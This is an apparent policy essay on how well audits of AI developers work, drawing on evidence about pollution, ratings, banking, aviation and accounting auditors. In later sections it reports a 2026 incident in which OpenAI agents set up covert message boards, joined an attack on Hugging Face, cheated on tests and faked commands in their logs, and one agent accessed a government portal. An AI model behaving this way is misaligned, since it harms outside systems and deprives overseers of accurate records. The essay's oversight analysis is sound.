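Whether surprise is worth having at an AI developer depends on how quickly the developer can stop a violation and how much evidence remains.

| Violation | Time needed to suspend it | Evidence that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too few security staff on duty | Days | Rotas, slow responses to alerts |
| Too many people able to copy a model | Minutes | Log of changes to permissions |
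| Monitoring of AI agents switched off | Minutes | Gap in the monitoring log |
| Training run larger than declared | Impossible once finished | Records of computing power, cloud bills |
| Safety test skipped before release | Impossible after release | Missing or late test results |
| Release without the required approval | Impossible after release | Dated record of the decision |

A developer cannot suspend the violations in the last three rows during an audit. It can run a skipped test later, but it must also falsify the date to hide the violation. If the records are genuine, a scheduled auditor is nearly as likely to find these violations as an unannounced one. The only advantage of surprise is that the developer has less time to alter the records.

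For the violations in the first three rows, an auditor can get much of the benefit of a surprise visit by announcing a visit for January and, on arrival, choosing three weeks of the past year at random and asking for their logs. If the developer had understaffed its security team for 11 months, the sample would almost certainly include at least one understaffed week. If it had relaxed its security for only six weeks, the sample would have a 31% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about a 12% chance that a single surprise visit would fall within the lapse. Using software to read the logs for all 52 weeks would raise the chance of detection further.

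This method fails if the developer controls the logs. American local governments run many of their own air monitors, and Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 of them for shutdowns that coincided with forecasts of bad air. They found suspicious clusters of shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI developer could blame a missing week of logs on a technical fault. Auditors could have the logs copied continuously to a system the developer cannot edit. They could also treat an unexplained gap as a finding in itself, like the simulated rule against small samples.

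### What surprise access would cost

Extra audits are probably the smallest part of the cost of unpredictable dates. If each second-level audit costs $1 million, fully random dates with the same average delay would raise the yearly bill for five developers from $5 million to about $6.7 million. Auditing each developer on one secret date a year would add almost nothing, but auditors would have to be available at short notice.

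Security is a harder problem. If a developer must admit inspectors without notice, thieves and foreign agents could pose as inspectors to get in. The developer could agree in advance on a list of vetted auditors and confirm each visit with their employer, but spies would want a list of people who can demand immediate access to unreleased models. Remote access avoids having to admit anyone in person, but it creates another account for an attacker to steal.

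A surprise visit may also come when the few engineers who can answer the auditor's questions are busy dealing with a break-in or preparing a release. Letting the developer postpone the visit would give it time to hide a violation. The auditor could instead copy the relevant logs as soon as it gives notice and hold the interviews a week later.

Audit dates would be hard to keep secret in such a small industry. If one team audited all five developers and spent two months at each, a developer that heard the team was at a rival would know that its own audit was probably still weeks away. Secret dates also make it easier for an understaffed agency to skip an audit, because nobody outside the agency knows that one was due. The agency could file its dates with a court and publish them at the end of the year.

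Evaluators who already work inside a developer avoid some of these drawbacks. When METR's staff at Anthropic arrive on a given morning, nobody can tell from this that an inspection is coming. They can also keep secret which team's records they will open next. OpenAI's pilots are more predictable, because the company has announced how long some of them will last.

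## Does it matter who employs and pays the auditor?

An auditor who arrives on the right day can still leave a violation out of the report. Studies that compare inspectors with different employers or payment terms are directly relevant to this reporting probability, r. The most informative one took place in Gujarat, alongside the experiment with extra inspections.

### How private audits failed in Gujarat

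In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly private audits of highly polluting factories. An auditor visited a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The system had several safeguards that lawmakers now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit,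 but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The economists and the regulator tested a different arrangement at 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of them for a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
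- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- From the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

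To measure false reporting under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some of its plants late in the second year, without telling the auditors that anyone might check their readings. For particles from boiler chimneys, 59% of the repeated readings were above the legal limit, but only 7% of the auditors' readings were. In addition, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. Pollution varies from day to day, so two honest readings can differ, but this variation does not explain why so many more of the auditors' readings fell in that range.

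The next table is derived from the study's estimates and covers all the pollutants. Its last row is a net figure, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated readings above the limit | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Auditors' readings above the limit | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Auditors' figure as a share of the repeated figure | 35% | 86% |

In the basic model, this roughly corresponds to d × r rising from 0.35 to 0.86. In the running example, that would lower the audit rate needed to deter a violation from 29% to 12%.

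Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported about 18 percentage points fewer readings as within the limit at the reformed plants. The improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors, because the same firms reported more truthfully when the plant did not choose or pay them and could not prevent a second check of their work. A government may therefore gain little from licensing only competent auditors if it does not also change who chooses, pays and checks them.

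### What more honest reports did to pollution

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at plants under the old one, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

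Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or had its electricity cut off more than 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More truthful audits therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to change. For the others, r had risen but F was still low. An independent audit of an AI developer would have the same weakness if the authorities acted only on the most alarming findings.

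Every reformed plant received all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which of them produced the results. The sample was too small to test them separately, and the researchers expected them to depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the data. If plants still choose their auditors, re-checks have to outweigh the business an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment achieves little if the fee does not cover the cost of the measurements.

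Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell throughout the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but every auditor at those plants became eligible for it at once, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system reported more accurately after a recent re-check of one of their plants. Both findings favour checking auditors' work, but neither isolates the effect of random assignment or pooled payment.

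The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit of lower pollution was about $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants and auditors might have learned to collude with the colleges that did the re-checks.

### Ratings and factory audits

Bond ratings make it easier to study the effect of payment separately, because one agency changed who paid it while another agency's ratings of the same bonds provided a comparison. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Moody's both assess how likely bond issuers, the organisations that borrow the money, are to repay. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970. S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers.

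Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compare Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up by a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money.

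S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that payment biased the ratings, because a general correction of earlier ratings that were too strict would have affected the other bonds too.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, prefers the issuer-pays model to payment by investors or governments. It points out that even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008, securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities roughly correctly, but they could still have rated them all too generously. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities.

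In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but doubts that removing agencies' incentive to please issuers would be enough to make ratings accurate. An agency that no longer needs to please issuers may still have no reason to work hard. The Gujarat reform fits this view, since it removed the plants' control over auditors and also rewarded accuracy.

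Factory audits give some idea of how much payment matters when the audited firm has less control. Western brands often require their suppliers to pass inspections of working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such inspections by one large auditing company at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared inspections of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories do not explain the results.

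| Feature of the audit | Change in violations reported, from an average of 6.5 |
|---|---|
| Supplier or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| Team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| Most highly trained member has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| Team of women, instead of men | 0.35 more (about 6%) |
| Visit is unannounced | 0.2 more, not statistically significant |

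The 8% effect is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands nearly always decided which factories faced an audit and who paid for it. A supplier that paid for its audit usually could not look for a more lenient auditor. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that letting developers choose and replace their auditors is a bigger problem than letting them pay the auditors.

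The results also support the worry that auditors grow too close to the people they inspect, though the effect is modest. On these estimates, about two more training courses would offset the loss from sending back a familiar auditor. More experienced teams also reported more violations, up to a point. Qualified AI auditors are scarce, so a rule that forced out experienced ones every year could reduce skill more than it increased independence.

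Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors recorded, so they do not know how many the auditors missed. Auditors have sometimes missed serious dangers. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of people, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

### When auditors compete

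Many US states leave vehicle emissions tests to private garages. A garage has good reason to pass a polluting car, because a satisfied driver may return for years of repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages in New York State to see whether competition made garages more likely to pass polluting cars.

Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each additional competitor mattered less than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition. Garages with loyal customers responded less to competition.

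The study did not assign competitors at random, and garages may cluster in places where the cars differ. Bennett and colleagues address this by comparing older and newer cars. Cars built before 1996 take a tailpipe test that a mechanic can rig, while newer ones report faults through an onboard computer. Competition raised pass rates much more for the older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate, and real differences between neighbourhoods would not easily explain that gap.

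Competition between AI verifiers could therefore lower r even if it also improved their methods. Tamper-resistant records that a regulator can also read, such as a log of the computing power used for training, could limit the damage. Like a car's onboard computer, they leave the auditor less room for leniency. Judging whether a safeguard is adequate leaves more room, as the old tailpipe test did.

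Some markets may resist the pressure better than others. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that a market of many small firms need not be vulnerable if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction. An auditor might feel much worse about hiding evidence of a dangerous AI model than a mechanic does about passing an old car. Auditors might also specialise in cybersecurity or biological risks, but a developer that needed only one general auditor could still compare them all on leniency.

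### Two public employers

Inspectors on a public salary don't need to please a paying customer, but they are not all equally strict. State and federal examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, under a rotation that followed a 1994 law. Each bank is due for an examination every 12 or 18 months and cannot choose whether the next examiner is state or federal. After each examination, the examiner gives the bank a rating based on its capital, loans, management and other features.

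*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same bank. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

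The consequences suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than federal examiners too harsh. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures and more banks that could not repay the aid they received in the financial crisis. Weak local economies might explain some of this correlation, but a wider gap between the two examiners at a particular bank also predicted serious trouble at that bank.

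The main reason for the leniency seems to have been concern for the local economy, since the gap grew with local unemployment. State agencies with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job there, which weakens one common argument against government inspectors, at least for banks. The concern for local economies strengthens another, which is that a government dependent on its AI developers for growth or military power has a reason to be lenient that better pay and rules on later employment would not remove.

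Two of the four economists worked for Federal Reserve banks when they wrote the first draft, and the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors they found to be stricter. The association of state supervisors, CSBS (2012), sent them comments on that draft. The rotation protects the comparison from the most obvious bias, because neither the banks nor the examiners chose which examiners would come at what time.

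SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes one defence of the dual system, which is that strict federal examiners may make banks more willing to confide in state examiners, as in a "good cop/bad cop" interrogation. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because examiners cooperating in this way would be unlikely to keep reversing each other's decisions. They also found that supervision was stricter before the rotation began, when both examined a bank in the same period. If a government wants two auditors to check an AI developer, it should probably have both do so in the same period instead of taking turns.

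### Public and private inspectors of hospitals

American hospitals allow a more direct comparison of public and private inspectors. To treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, a hospital can pay a private accreditor or have a state agency inspect it. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared the two groups of hospitals using records of more than four million patients.

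Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at hospitals inspected by the state. The difference did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. The death rate after common operations was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted 22.4% of medical patients within 30 days, slightly below the 23.2% at state-inspected hospitals.

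Hospitals that paid their inspectors thus did not provide noticeably worse care than hospitals inspected by the state. But hospitals choose who inspects them, and small rural hospitals more often rely on the state, so the comparison cannot show what effect either kind of inspection has. It also measures patients' health, not whether the inspectors found violations.

The private accreditor did badly on that second question. GAO reported in 2004 that state agencies had re-inspected 500 hospitals accredited by the largest private body. They found serious deficiencies at 157, and the accreditor had missed the problem at 123 of those. The two results can both be true if many of the missed deficiencies had little effect on patient deaths, or if state inspectors found violations without getting hospitals to improve. The re-inspections also took place before the accreditor began making unannounced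 visits.

### Boeing's engineers as inspectors

A regulator can also let a company's own employees carry out official checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei has held up as a model for regulating AI, has long done this because it has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft. At Boeing, selected employees decided on the FAA's behalf whether designs met federal rules, while Boeing paid their salaries and managed their careers.

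Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating how the FAA came to approve the design.

The committee's 2020 final report describes several times when Boeing employees with FAA duties knew of a problem and did not pass it on. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In the model's terms, the employees with FAA duties had the access and skill for a high d, but their employer had ways to lower r. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, so keeping all the work inside the agency might not have been enough.

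The case is evidence of how delegation can fail when the company is under commercial pressure and the regulator has stopped examining important changes closely. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not know. One inquiry cannot show how often delegation fails, though, and flying became much safer over the decades in which the FAA relied on manufacturers' employees.

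In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. Congress also introduced penalties for companies that interfere with those employees' work. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's internal audit team would need similar powers, because the team's access would otherwise depend on managers who wanted to release the model.

### Inspecting the auditors

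The closest existing institution to Brundage and colleagues' "auditor of auditors" is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock markets. Congress created it in 2002 after auditors failed to detect frauds at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. The board can investigate audit firms, fine them, and bar them from auditing listed companies.

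The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and check whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinions. This resembles the re-check in Gujarat, except that the board's inspectors mainly review the auditor's files instead of taking new measurements.

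Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors in countries that refused to allow its inspections. Auditors that could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the possibility of inspection does seem to have made auditors more willing to criticise the companies that paid them.

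Inspection may also drive out weak auditors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms left the US market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) passed, and that these were generally of lower quality than the firms that stayed. The accounting market had enough other firms to manage without them. But if equally strict inspections caused three of six AI verifiers to withdraw, the remaining three might be better but could not cover every developer.

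The board has not made audits reliable. In 2023 its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, although the rate across all audits is probably lower because inspectors favor risky ones. The inspectors can be compromised too. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired former board staff and obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly for that conduct. An auditor that knows which audits will be re-checked can prepare for them, just as a developer can prepare for an audit it can predict.

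Congress let companies choose and pay their auditors. It required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years, but it did not require companies to change audit firms. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported requiring this. The PCAOB therefore shows what re-checks and penalties can achieve when the basic conflict of interest remains.

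### Which features AI audit rules have

Whether auditors work for the government or a private firm matters less than the debate over the two suggests. Gujarat's private auditors became far more truthful while remaining private, and two groups of government bank examiners disagreed about the same banks. There is stronger evidence that it matters who selects the auditor, how the auditor is paid, whether audits are independently re-checked and what consequences a report has.

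| Feature | Main evidence | Presence in AI rules and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited company selects the auditor | Gujarat, as part of a package | ARI's plan, for a second verifier; Illinois and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose |
| The company does not control the fee | Gujarat; S&P's ratings; factory audits | Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit ban fees that depend on the result, but the developer pays |
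| Others re-check a sample of the work | Gujarat; the PCAOB | ARI's plan; optional for the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act |
| The auditor loses by hiding a violation | Accuracy pay in Gujarat; the PCAOB | Loss of licence under the FRONTIER Act |
| A reported violation costs the company enough to matter | Gujarat, where mainly the worst polluters improved | Daily fines for some violations under the FRONTIER Act; much smaller maximum fines in Illinois |

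Under government inspection, the company does not choose the inspector or control the fee. But government inspection does not provide the other three features, which is why some public inspectors are lenient. Private audits can have all five, but the Illinois law lets the developer choose the auditor and pay it directly, the two powers that most compromised the old system in Gujarat.

A pooled scheme for five frontier developers would be simple to finance. Each could pay $1.2 million a year to a public body, which would assign the auditors. The body would spend $1 million on each second-level audit and $200,000 on having another team re-check a fifth of the findings. The scheme would cost $6 million a year, or $5 million without re-checks. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor has a lot to learn about its client, as it would at an AI developer.

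If a second team repeated a random 20% of an auditor's checks, it would expose habitual leniency more reliably than a single lie. If the auditor falsified only the most important finding, the second team would have a 20% chance of re-checking it. The second team should therefore always repeat the few checks that could stop a release and sample only from the rest.

No experiment has yet tested the separate effects of random assignment, pooled payment, re-checks and pay for accuracy, or compared public and private auditors with the same incentives. It is also unclear how well random assignment would work in a very small market. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served several hundred plants, so a plant had little chance to reward a particular auditor later. If a handful of organisations took turns auditing five AI developers, each would expect to audit every developer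 again. A developer could also reward a lenient auditor with a research contract, unless the rules also forbade that.

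## Can an auditor find and report violations at an AI developer?

An auditor with no reason to please the developer still has to find a violation and get the finding to someone who can act on it. Suppose an auditor finds 10% of violations and can report half of those, so that d × r is 0.05. In the running example, a violation gains the developer $10 million and the penalty is $100 million. Even with an audit in every period, the developer expects to lose only $5 million, so it violates. Deterring it would take an impossible audit rate of 200%, whether the auditor works for a government or a private firm. With yearly audits, an accidental failure would last 19 and a half years on average before a report reached someone who could end it.

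### What the auditor can see

An auditor can't tell from a chatbot's answers whether the developer skipped a test or understaffed its security team, so auditors need more than a model's public interface. The table compares what an auditor can find with different kinds of access.

| Access | Violations it can reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A released model lacks a promised safeguard | Skipped tests, weak security, anything that happens inside the company |
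| The model without its safeguards | A dangerous ability that filters normally conceal | Whether anyone at the company knew about it |
| Logs and documents | Missing tests, late approvals, gaps in monitoring | Unrecorded decisions, falsified records |
| Interviews with staff | Unwritten decisions, pressure to approve a release | Whatever staff do not know or are afraid to mention |

An auditor with access to several of these sources can check one against another. If an engineer says a test took two weeks but the log shows two hours, at least one of them is wrong.

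Public access helps an auditor least with models that only the developer's staff can run. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). An auditor who tested only the products on sale would not have encountered that model.

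A lot of data does not guarantee a high d either. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents accomplishes no more than one with none. He thinks auditors primarily need access to people. He exaggerates, since software can search a million documents for a missing approval. But someone has to tell the auditor which approvals to look for.

### Vague promises and immature tests

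Even an auditor who sees everything may be unable to tell whether a developer has broken a vague promise, such as a promise of "appropriate" security. If the developer instead promises that at most 50 employees can copy a model, the auditor can count the employees with that access. Suppose half of all violations are debatable and the auditor gives the developer the benefit of the doubt on those. An auditor who would otherwise report 80% of violations then reports 40%, and the audit rate needed to deter violations doubles.

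A developer can keep to the letter of a precise promise while ignoring its purpose. For example, it might limit copying to 50 employees but give all of them weak passwords. So an auditor needs some freedom to judge whether a safeguard works. But Krywko notes that there is no standard yet for what a rigorous AI audit involves, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions.

The tests that auditors rely on can also be wrong. When the July attack began, OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into software through a particular weakness. According to METR, ExploitGym's makers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, so a model that solved every solvable task would score about 60–70%. If a framework required extra safeguards above a score of 75%, no model could reach that threshold without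 cheating, however dangerous it was. The impossible tasks also led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that search led to the attack. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Failures the developer has not noticed

A developer knows when it has skipped a safety test, but it may not know what one of its agents has done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal, and the company did not learn of this until August. By October, OpenAI had spent months reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying organisations whose systems they had affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

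Penalties cannot directly deter a failure that the developer does not notice, but they can make the developer monitor its agents properly, because it knows how many people and how much computing power it devotes to monitoring. An auditor can therefore do more about unnoticed failures by testing the monitoring than by searching for the failures. Even an auditor who recognised every failure would, with yearly audits, find each one an average of six months after it happened, so a developer that reads its own logs carefully should usually find it first.

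An auditor might have noticed earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI researchers told METR that the company's models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, about two months before the attack. An auditor who read records of training runs in June could have asked what the company was doing about the message boards.

Heavy penalties for every discovered failure could lead developers to monitor their own work less carefully, since they can't disclose failures they haven't found. A regulator could avoid this by punishing weak monitoring severely and being more lenient about failures that developers report themselves.

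### A worked case: auditing data deletion

So far d has been a fixed number, but an auditor can usually raise it by looking harder. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models this for privacy laws that let people demand the deletion of their personal data. If a company has already trained a model on the data, the model retains some of its influence even after the company deletes the file. Retraining a large model from scratch is too expensive, so companies can use "machine unlearning", which removes most of the influence at lower cost. More thorough unlearning makes the model perform worse.

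In the game, the company chooses how much influence to leave, which the paper measures with a number ε. At ε = 0 the model is indistinguishable from one that never saw the data. At the same time, the auditor chooses how many inspections (m) to carry out, and each is a statistical test for traces of the data. Neither sees the other's choice. The company fails the audit if it fails a single test. It then pays a fine and has to delete the data to a required standard. Leaving out a small correction for false alarms, the probability that the auditor catches the company is

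1 − e^(−mε)

When ε is 0.1, one inspection has a 10% chance of catching the company, ten have a 63% chance and thirty have a 95% chance. When ε is 1, a single inspection has a 63% chance, so extra inspections matter most when the violation is subtle.

The auditor cares about thorough deletion and about money, meaning fines minus the cost of inspections. Because the company cannot see how many inspections are coming, the auditor cannot influence how thoroughly it deletes, and so chooses the number of inspections that brings in the most money. The next table applies the paper's formula with a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per inspection. The model allows fractions of an inspection, which can be read as averages.

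| Influence left (ε) | Inspections the auditor chooses | Chance of catching the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

Inspecting is not worthwhile when violations are slight, and a few inspections are enough when they are flagrant. The paper's main result follows from this. As more people demand deletion, the company deletes less thoroughly, because removing more data damages the model more. If fines are high and requests are numerous, the auditor responds by inspecting less, yet catches the company more often. If fines are low or requests are few, it inspects more.

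Lin and colleagues also let the auditor announce the number of inspections in advance. This always increases the auditor's total payoff, as Maschler's work on commitment would suggest. But an auditor that puts enough weight on money announces fewer inspections than it would otherwise carry out, and the company deletes less thoroughly. An agency that kept the fines it imposed on AI developers might also be tempted to announce fewer inspections.

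The paper assumes the auditor uses the best test theoretically possible, so real auditors would detect fewer violations. It also treats inspections as independent, although it acknowledges that tests of the same model may share errors. Finally, it assumes the auditor knows how much deletion harms the model, reports every failed test and collects every fine.

Because one failed test is enough to fail an audit, companies that comply can also be fined. The paper's simulations use a required standard of ε = 0.1. By the formula above, a company that exactly meets this standard fails an audit of ten inspections 63% of the time. More inspections therefore increase wrongful fines as well as the detection rate, and wrongful fines weaken deterrence, as the earlier analysis of false alarms showed.

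The evidence for the model is thin. Lin and colleagues checked the trade-off between deletion and performance only on a program that recognises handwritten digits, with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training images. They also argue that enforcement in Europe and China fits their predictions. European data-protection authorities imposed fines in only 1.3% of investigations between 2018 and 2023, and some have increased their audits, while China has steeper fines and reduced audits in 2025. This comparison is at most an illustration, because the two regions can differ for many other reasons. More generally, an auditor with a limited budget can expose an AI developer's gross violations with fairly few tests, but may need many to expose a developer that falls slightly short of compliance.

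### What METR was allowed to see and publish

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how a developer's terms can affect both d and r. The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. In their first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back for a third visit and supplied nearly 1,200 records, some of which were also in the earlier set. All of them included the agents' unedited reasoning.

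METR then tested whether it had collected enough agent records. It took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors could use the same method with other evidence, for instance by taking a random sample of cloud-computing bills and asking the developer for the training run behind each.

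About 7% of the records contained faked commands, where an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind, but could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to consider that the agents, as well as the company, may have altered the evidence.

The investigators could request data and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search the company's systems themselves or question the research model that carried out most of the attack. The agreed scope covered what the agents did and why, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR had proposed that outside investigations should also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident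 METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR could describe the scope and terms of its work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. The two organisations agreed on wording to mark the cuts. METR also stated at the top that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. Such a statement helps readers who trust METR, but they cannot check it.

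METR took no fee, but it was concerned that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. It wrote that this concern had influenced its judgement while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. An auditor who needs the developer's invitation can thus have a reason to soften a report even when unpaid.

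A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral investigator with editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. That would offer better protection than a voluntary agreement. However, METR obtained a thousand unredacted records within weeks of the attack without any law compelling their release, and its report disclosed how many agents had taken part.

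Anthropic's proposed terms are narrower. Amodei reserved a right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that reserving any such right in a first proposal defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, the law professor, expects political and commercial considerations to decide what a company removes. Some cuts are necessary, because a full description of a security weakness would help thieves. But "proprietary" could cover almost anything about how a company trains its models. A regulator that received the full report could check whether each cut was justified, but neither arrangement provides for this.

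### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors depend on employees to explain documents and point out what they omit. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and two of them linked their dismissal to contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Associated Press'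 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the letter the three published said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed access to the inbox for her work and later could not get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI disputes this account. It says an investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ, OpenAI also claims that they had done so more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and remains committed to embedding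 outside assessors. It has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or how. METR declined to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts which side is right. A company is entitled to punish leaks, and an auditor's access to confidential material depends on staff keeping it safe. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to cut ties with METR, but METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November.

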